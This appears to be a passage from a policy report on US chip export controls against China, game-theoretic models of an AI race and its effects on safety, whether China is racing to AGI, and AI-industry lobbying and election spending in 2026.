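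Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas compute. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

A longer interval between releases increases the average delay, even if each new model is as good as before. Suppose a Moonshot model is three months behind at release and nine months behind when its successor arrives six months later. With a year between releases, it would be 15 months behind by the end, and the average delay would rise from six months to nine. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other developers release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible delay at up to nine months.

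Moonshot's figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule allows licences and exempts small data centres. The Business Times also reports that Zhipu has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027.

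The November rule cannot have caused the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index either. The gap had already reached 12 points about a month before 8 December, and developers had probably done most of the training for the models on that list before the rule took effect. Earlier controls may have contributed, and so may the growing use of AI in American research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own Claude models has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. If this trend continues, developers will be able to use extra compute to do more research with AI as well as to train bigger models, and the compute gap will matter more than it has so far. Rhodium Group treats this as the central uncertainty in the debate.

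### Do they speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of the controls expect them to lead China to make more chips and more efficient models. The Cipher Brief cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example of that efficiency. In late November, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up China's move to domestic chips.

China makes far more AI chips than it did, though Huawei still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Critics of the controls can therefore point to China's growing production, and supporters to its widening lag behind the United States.

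Efficiency has helped Chinese developers more than domestic chips have. But when a lab publishes its methods, American competitors can use them too, with far more compute. Efficient training therefore lets a developer with few chips keep competing, but it does not necessarily bring that developer closer to the leader.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after R1's release, listed five assumptions in American AI policy. One was that controls could confine Chinese AI competition to its home market. That assumption has clearly failed, since developers around the world now use Chinese open models. Another was that controls would throttle China's own chip production, which has held up better, mainly because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced memory.

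The critics' argument was a stronger reason not to impose the controls in 2022 than it is to relax them now. Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry long before the controls, but losing access to Nvidia's best chips made this more urgent. But when Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own chipmakers. Relaxing the controls does not restore the trust they destroyed, and Chinese officials have to assume the next president could reverse the decision.

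### Why there is no clean test

To measure the effect of the controls, we would need to know how China's AI industry would have developed without them, and no other country is a good substitute. European developers can buy any chip they can afford, yet they are further from the frontier than Chinese developers, so access to chips is not sufficient. But Chinese companies have a large home market and many engineers, so we cannot infer from Europe what they would have done with unlimited chips.

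Comparing China before and after the controls does not work well either. Companies stockpiled chips before each new rule, so the effects arrived late. BIS changed the rules in 2023, 2025 and twice in 2026, while American companies were spending enormous sums on data centres that would have widened the compute gap even without the controls. The goal is also vague, and the Asia Society reports that critics complain the restrictions lack "clearly defined or measurable security gains".

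Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, offer a useful comparison. Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips abroad, while DeepSeek has trained mostly at home on chips it already had. The distillation crackdown affects both. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and DeepSeek's do not, the remote-access rule is the most likely cause. If both slow down equally, the distillation crackdown or a general chip shortage becomes a better explanation. Two companies are a very small sample, and DeepSeek's plan to use Huawei chips on a large scale complicates the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than the national averages.

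## Whether it is a race, and what racing does to safety

People who call the US–China rivalry a race usually mean a winner-takes-all contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would far outdo them. A lead of a few months would matter enormously in such a contest, but much less if the runner-up could arrive a little later and still compete. The worry is that each side will neglect safety to build such AI first.

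### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins, so being more careful lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

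A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance at

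s = μ / (e × n)

(or at full safety, if that comes to more than 1). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the figure is 80 percent. The formulas in the paper give these results for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
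| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI in which disaster becomes more likely as enmity between teams grows, and is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, e, so the closest races are the most dangerous. This gives supporters of export controls an argument, since a bigger American lead would leave more room for caution. But controls may also increase enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 while raising e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

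The result on information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Their model seems closer to the position of two governments that watch each other for years, although they modelled firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

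### Rivalry and shared losses

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's security as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

When the rivalry weight ψ (psi) is 0, a state cares only about its own capability, and when it is 1, a gain for its rival hurts it as much as an equal gain of its own helps. Catalini and his co-authors conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

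Their formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides, but it is easy to add one. Suppose ψ = 1, racing raises a state's capability by 10, and each state that races adds an expected loss of L to both. A state's score is then:

| Its choice | L = 5, rival pauses | L = 5, rival races | L = 15, rival pauses | L = 15, rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0 | −15 | 0 | −25 |
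| Race | 5 | −10 | −5 | −30 |

At L = 5, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up at −10 instead of the 0 it would get if both paused. The better choice switches to pausing at L = 10, where a state's own share of the added danger equals its gain in capability, so at L = 15 each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

The rivalry weight, ψ, doesn't affect that choice. Racing changes a state's score by 10 − L whatever the value of ψ, because it doesn't change the rival's capability. But ψ does affect how bad the outcome is when both race. At L = 5 and ψ = 0, two racing states end up at 0, no worse than if both had paused. A dilemma can also arise without any rivalry. At L = 7 and ψ = 0, both states race and end up at −4, because each ignores the danger it creates for the other.

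Rivalry does affect decisions once a state can hold its rival back. A chip control that reduces US capability by 1 unit and China's by 3 is worth 3ψ − 1 to the United States, where ψ is the rivalry weight. The control is worthwhile if ψ is above one-third. In this simple setting, the rivalry weight explains export controls better than it explains racing.

### When self-interest favours a halt

Much of the disagreement among theorists is about how large the shared loss is and whether pausing reduces it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

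A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states C. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1. The Cold War-style question for each government is how large C must be before it prefers to pause. If its rival is pausing, it should pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

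Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racer's win is safe, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. (The e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) B measures the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. The formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
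| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For equal states in the first row, both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. A government that considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause, even if its rival does not. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.

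When one state has a large lead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. If C is above 3.6, both pause.

The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge is uncertain. If racing brought the same boost with only a 1 percent risk, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 38. In this model, a pause means slower, safer development that still produces a winner, not an indefinite ban under which nobody gets the prize.

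States act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters from experts, American opinion polls, and new safety institutes in the United States and allied countries. Little of it concerns how Chinese leaders see the risk, which matters just as much in the model.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger favours restraint. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety research. Among the equilibria they mainly study, only racing is possible at low risk, both racing and restraint are possible at intermediate risk, and only restraint is possible at high risk. For example, profits might grow at 40 percent a year if both firms raced and at 20 percent if both held capability to the pace of safety research. Both would then gain from restraint if racing carried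 a constant disaster risk of more than 20 percent a year.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion: a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. In this model, two states are close to deploying AGI. Let V be the prize, π the probability that the AGI is safe, D the loss to each state if it is not, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

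leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the state's choice between them. The state deploys as soon as πV exceeds I.

If π = 0.8, D = 200, I = 10 and V = 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40. Each state therefore prefers to lead, although deployment leaves both worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes V for which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of π, D and I, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the region.

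Believing that you are the safer competitor makes matters worse. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it loses another 20 by following, twice what it loses by deploying. It would therefore deploy even if the prize were worthless. This temptation applies to American and Chinese officials who think the world would be safer if their own country reached AGI first.

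Tan proposes sharing the prize and imposing financial penalties for unsafe deployment. In the original example, guaranteeing the loser about 44 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two states together. Such a promise would be hard to enforce against a country that had just become far more powerful than its rival.

The disaster term cancels only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway and with the same risk. In the example with L, each state that races adds to the danger, so pausing removes some of it. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, unlike a RAND study in which states can still choose whether to start one. In the RAND study, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. It therefore matters a great deal whether China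 and the United States are already committed to racing.

### Is China racing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. By that definition, a country can invest heavily in AI without racing.

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to AGI while Chinese policy puts long-term development first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem set on racing. They quote a book chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors have commercial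 reasons to promote it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the most detailed evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use, rather than to a weapon that one country might monopolise.

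These accounts are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues cite that research. But the Chinese plans are public, so anyone can check what they contain.

Those who believe China is racing point to its companies. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a moratorium by citing a roadmap to superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. A company could build it without a national plan, and the state could then take control of it. A government that intended to race would also have good reasons not to announce it.

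Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. This is a poor comparison because Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba alone plans to invest four times as much as Microsoft did. American spending on data centres is still much larger overall, but lower Chinese spending could reflect a shortage of chips as easily as a lack of ambition.

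Beijing's handling of the H200 is better evidence. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world within a few years, it would want every powerful chip it could get. Instead, it kept most of the approved H200s off the mainland to protect China's chipmakers. It may think its long-term chances depend on making its own chips, but turning chips away would still be a strange choice if it expected the race to end soon. As Rendall and colleagues note, Washington's willingness to sell the H200 suggests that the United States has not consistently raced either.

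The evidence supports a commercial race between companies more strongly than a race between governments. That could change, partly because each government responds to what it believes about the other. The White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that, at a meeting in Shanghai shortly afterward, a Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

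### What the winner would get

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind the winner-takes-all view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI will eventually take over AI research, so the leading country's AI will improve fastest and no other country will be able to catch up. On this view, the leader could then develop weapons capable of disabling its rivals' defences, including their nuclear forces. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage.

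Fast progress alone does not make a lead permanent. Suppose capability doubles every six months in both countries and China is three months behind. The United States is always about 1.4 times as capable, and China reaches each level of capability three months later. The lead grows beyond three months only if the country ahead improves faster than the other, for example because its better models do better research.

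AI already leads a growing share of research at Anthropic, so this could happen. So far, though, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think espionage would soon erode a lead, or nuclear powers could find ways to protect their weapons.

Others see the prize as wide adoption. Their view fits what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", the idea that AI will do much of the work people do now but won't let one country overpower all the others. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic victory to securing oil rather than to building nuclear weapons.

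The right export controls depend on what a government is racing for. If it wants a decisive advantage, it should keep its best chips and models from its rival and from countries that might leak them. If it wants others to adopt its technology, it should sell widely and worry that controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Washington has done some of both by licensing exports of the H200 while restricting remote access.

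Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call a contest for adoption a race, because it has no finish line and the loser can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a contest has a smaller W, so a state needs less fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Events in 2026 fit a contest for adoption better, since an American lead of a few months has not stopped Chinese models from winning customers. But they don't rule out a decisive advantage later, because the doctrine is about what happens once AI does most AI research.

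### Staying ahead, and sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known argument that racing can improve safety. In 2024 he wrote that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use up part of that lead on safety research at the critical moment. The thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model give this argument some support, since the leader pauses more readily than an equal competitor would.

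Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out another argument for it. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, and those models could do some of the research. Slower development would then delay safety work too.

But a lead makes development safer only if the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They identify three dangers in racing: the United States might lose, the competition might lead to war (perhaps over Taiwan), and humans might lose control of AI. They say a race makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together.

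There is little direct evidence that rivalry with China has made AI less safe. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, so the decision may reflect commercial pressure at home.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed preventing a dangerous race through the threat of sabotage. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modelled it on nuclear deterrence. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, with cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres if necessary. No state would try to dominate the others this way, because it would expect to be sabotaged.

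Rendall and colleagues report doubts that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more plausible if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack therefore works only if each side can tell how far the other has got. This is difficult because AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of missiles, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies' internal models can be ahead of the ones they release. A government could miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a project that wasn't one.

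## What the dominant firms want from the rivalry

Governments get much of their information about AI from the companies that build it, and those companies profit more from some policies than from others. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China serves the United States, and would earn more if officials agreed. Anthropic argues for strict export controls, which would slow some of its cheapest competitors. These arguments can still be right, but knowing who profits from them helps identify which claims most need checking.

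### Interests layer by layer

In this table, public support means subsidies, government contracts and help with electricity and building permits.

| Type of company | Tighter chip controls | More public support | Lighter AI regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sellers (Nvidia, AMD) | Lose Chinese sales | Gain, because customers build more data centres | Gain indirectly, if customers expand faster |
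| Cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google) | Lose some Chinese customers but face less competition for chips | Gain directly | Gain |
| Closed-model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Gain, because Chinese rivals slow down | Gain | Save money, but may lose an advantage over smaller firms |
| American open-model developers | Gain against Chinese open models, unless controls reach published weights | Gain | Gain most, because they can't recall a published model |
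| Chinese chipmakers (Huawei, Cambricon) | Gain a protected home market but lose tools and memory | Gain | Little effect |
| Chinese model developers (Alibaba, Moonshot) | Lose computing power | Gain | Gain |

Chip sellers lose sales to export controls but gain sales from the rivalry, because companies and governments that fear falling behind buy more chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he wants American technology to win everywhere, including in China, which fits the company's interest in both fewer controls and continued rivalry.

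American cloud companies can do well under controls that regulate trade with China without ending it. They compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. Nvidia opposed it. American cloud companies also benefit from their exemption in the November 2026 rule on remote access, and would gain Chinese customers under Rhodium Group's "transactional" scenario.

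OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so chip controls cost them no sales there. Abiri records that when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both companies asked the government to share classified intelligence about threats. Anthropic added that American developers might have to move overseas if they could not get enough electricity.

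Closed-model developers have mixed interests in domestic regulation because compliance costs weigh less on large firms than on small ones. A safety team costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which has passed an annual rate of $65 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A large developer that supports regulation may therefore be protecting its position, though there is less reason to suspect this when a law exempts small firms.

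Open-model developers have used China to argue against restrictions on publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024, when Meta was publishing Llama, that closed models would not stop Chinese spies from stealing the technology and would mainly hurt American start-ups. Opponents of open weights also cite China, because it can download whatever Meta publishes. American companies that host open models have their own interest in the debate, since many of their customers want Chinese models.

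In China, the export controls set the interests of chipmakers against those of their customers. Huawei would face much stiffer competition if Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. Alibaba and ByteDance have to support national self-reliance in public, but both were among the approved buyers of Nvidia's H200, which suggests they still want Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia's case and Anthropic's

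Huang mainly argues that countries that build on American chips and software will also adopt American standards. He also said that foreign sales bring tax revenue and jobs to the United States, in a May 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He does not oppose every export control. He has said that American companies should get "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025), and at a Senate hearing in December 2026 he defended selling older chips abroad if the government permits it.

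This position reflects Huang's view, as Rhodium Group describes it, that using AI to help build its successors is another step in ordinary progress. If he is right, a few months' lead in computing power matters less than keeping the world's programmers on Nvidia's software.

Jensen Huang's commercial interest in China lies mostly in future sales, since the country brings in little of Nvidia's revenue today. His claim that China already has all the chips it needs is hard to reconcile with Huawei's unfilled orders. If the claim were true, Nvidia would also have few customers left to win there.

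Anthropic takes the opposite view, that a lead in computing power could soon become permanent. According to Rhodium Group's account of Anthropic's argument, AI that can build its own successors would also be dangerous enough to require limits on the pace of development, but the United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too. Chip controls would therefore help the United States slow down for safety as well as preserve its lead.

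In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the safety half of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that developers must slow down so that work on risks can keep up. Two months earlier, Anthropic had called for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

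Amodei has consistently held that the United States should stay ahead of China, but his position on the pace of American development has changed. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing it would hand power to adversaries, and in 2025 Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. He now wants American companies to slow down as well.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The belief behind the security argument has therefore also helped Anthropic raise money.

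But slowing down would hurt Anthropic too, because better models bring in customers. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. They would have good reason to object if they thought it only preserved a rival's lead, though all three might welcome rules that kept newcomers out.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges the security argument. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Anthropic's best answer is that AI that can do AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. This has not happened yet, so neither company can prove its case from past evidence.

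If either company is wrong, other people would suffer most of the harm. Nvidia would keep the revenue from chips that strengthened a hostile military. If China responded to strict controls by cutting off magnet exports, car makers would have to stop production while Anthropic faced weaker competition.

### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) found that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

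The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but the AI developers are catching up, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
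| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Export controls were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

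Nvidia's lobbying spending is a poor guide to its influence. The company spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, less than Anthropic's $1.97 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Axios (2025) had already reported that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Huang could also bargain with Trump directly, as he did over Nvidia's H20 revenue.

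Senators have been less receptive. In December 2025 Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* quotes a senator who did not blame Huang for promoting his company but would not go to him for "objective advice" on China. Huang declined to testify in public the following June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

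AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger network, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

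The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count. They spent $21.3 million of that, more than 40 percent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York candidate who co-authored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First spent more to support Bores than Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

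Neither side's spending had much visible effect in November. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the network's general election money went to safe seats, where a donation can earn the winner's gratitude but won't change the result. Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money may still influence lawmakers who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores, though election results wouldn't show it.

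### The Nvidia affair

Rhodium Group reports that, within a week of the midterms on 3 November, leaks alleged a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over its trade in Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. According to Rhodium, Jensen Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board.

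The chair then said the board did "not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board information, and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating, and the company has set up a board committee on export controls.

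House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The table draws mainly on *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) and a partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

| Allegation or suspicion | Reply | What investigators have established publicly |
| --- | --- | --- |
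| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Jensen Huang says he did not believe she did | Nothing conclusive |
| He gave her sensitive information | He denies it | Nothing conclusive; the directors' investigation continues |
| Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers | Huang says he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it thought would divert them | A Justice Department official says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia |
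| Commerce delayed action against Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer contacted BIS | Trump says Commerce Secretary Lutnick was careful not to upset China | Nothing conclusive; senators want Lutnick to testify on 17 December |

Senator Ruben Gallego said that spies influence people as well as collect secrets, and that Jensen Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress. Jensen Huang's denials do not address the possibility that she influenced him. No public evidence shows that she changed his views, and Nvidia's strong commercial reasons to oppose chip controls are enough to explain his lobbying.

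David Sacks, a Trump adviser on technology, doubted the spy story and suggested that the leakers disliked Huang's support for open-source AI. According to Rhodium Group, he described Huang's removal as a win for Anthropic's allies. This is also an allegation about motives, and no proof of it has been published.

The Justice Department's statement is somewhat persuasive, but it means only that officials have found no evidence so far, and the department answers to a president who had wanted Huang back. A report from the independent directors would be more persuasive if it explained why the board changed its mind within days.

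Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. This admission went against his company's interest and supports the government's case for stricter tracking, whatever investigators conclude about him.

### The China argument in Congress

Companies also use the rivalry to argue about rules at home. Leach studied how they did so in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, using about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped statements into themes and noted the beliefs about AI that recurred.

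Leach found three such beliefs. One was that AI will bring tremendous benefits, which senators often repeated without the witnesses' caveats. Another was that AI's development is inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

The third was AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and recommended America's market-driven one. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

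Leach shows that senators and companies shared a vocabulary, but not that companies created it or that it changed any votes. She quotes representative examples and does not count how often each theme appeared. She classifies ten witnesses as coming from industry, but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so industry witnesses were either a clear majority or just under half.

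Altman was a prominent exception to the opposition to regulation at the hearings, where he proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. But by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in Abiri).

### Does deregulation help a country win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that national security matters and asks whether deregulation improves it. It would do so only if speed produced a lasting lead, rules substantially slowed innovation, and the extra speed added more to security than the loss of safeguards took away.

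Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Rivals copy advances within months, he argues, so a country that weakens its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, could later help small groups make biological weapons, and might eventually leave humans unable to control advanced AI. If each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both end up less safe.

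He sees a similar process in Beijing. In July 2023, China's final rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for companies to obtain a licence before offering any service, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict political censorship. China therefore has quite a few AI rules, even though some American companies cite competition with it as a reason for having almost none.

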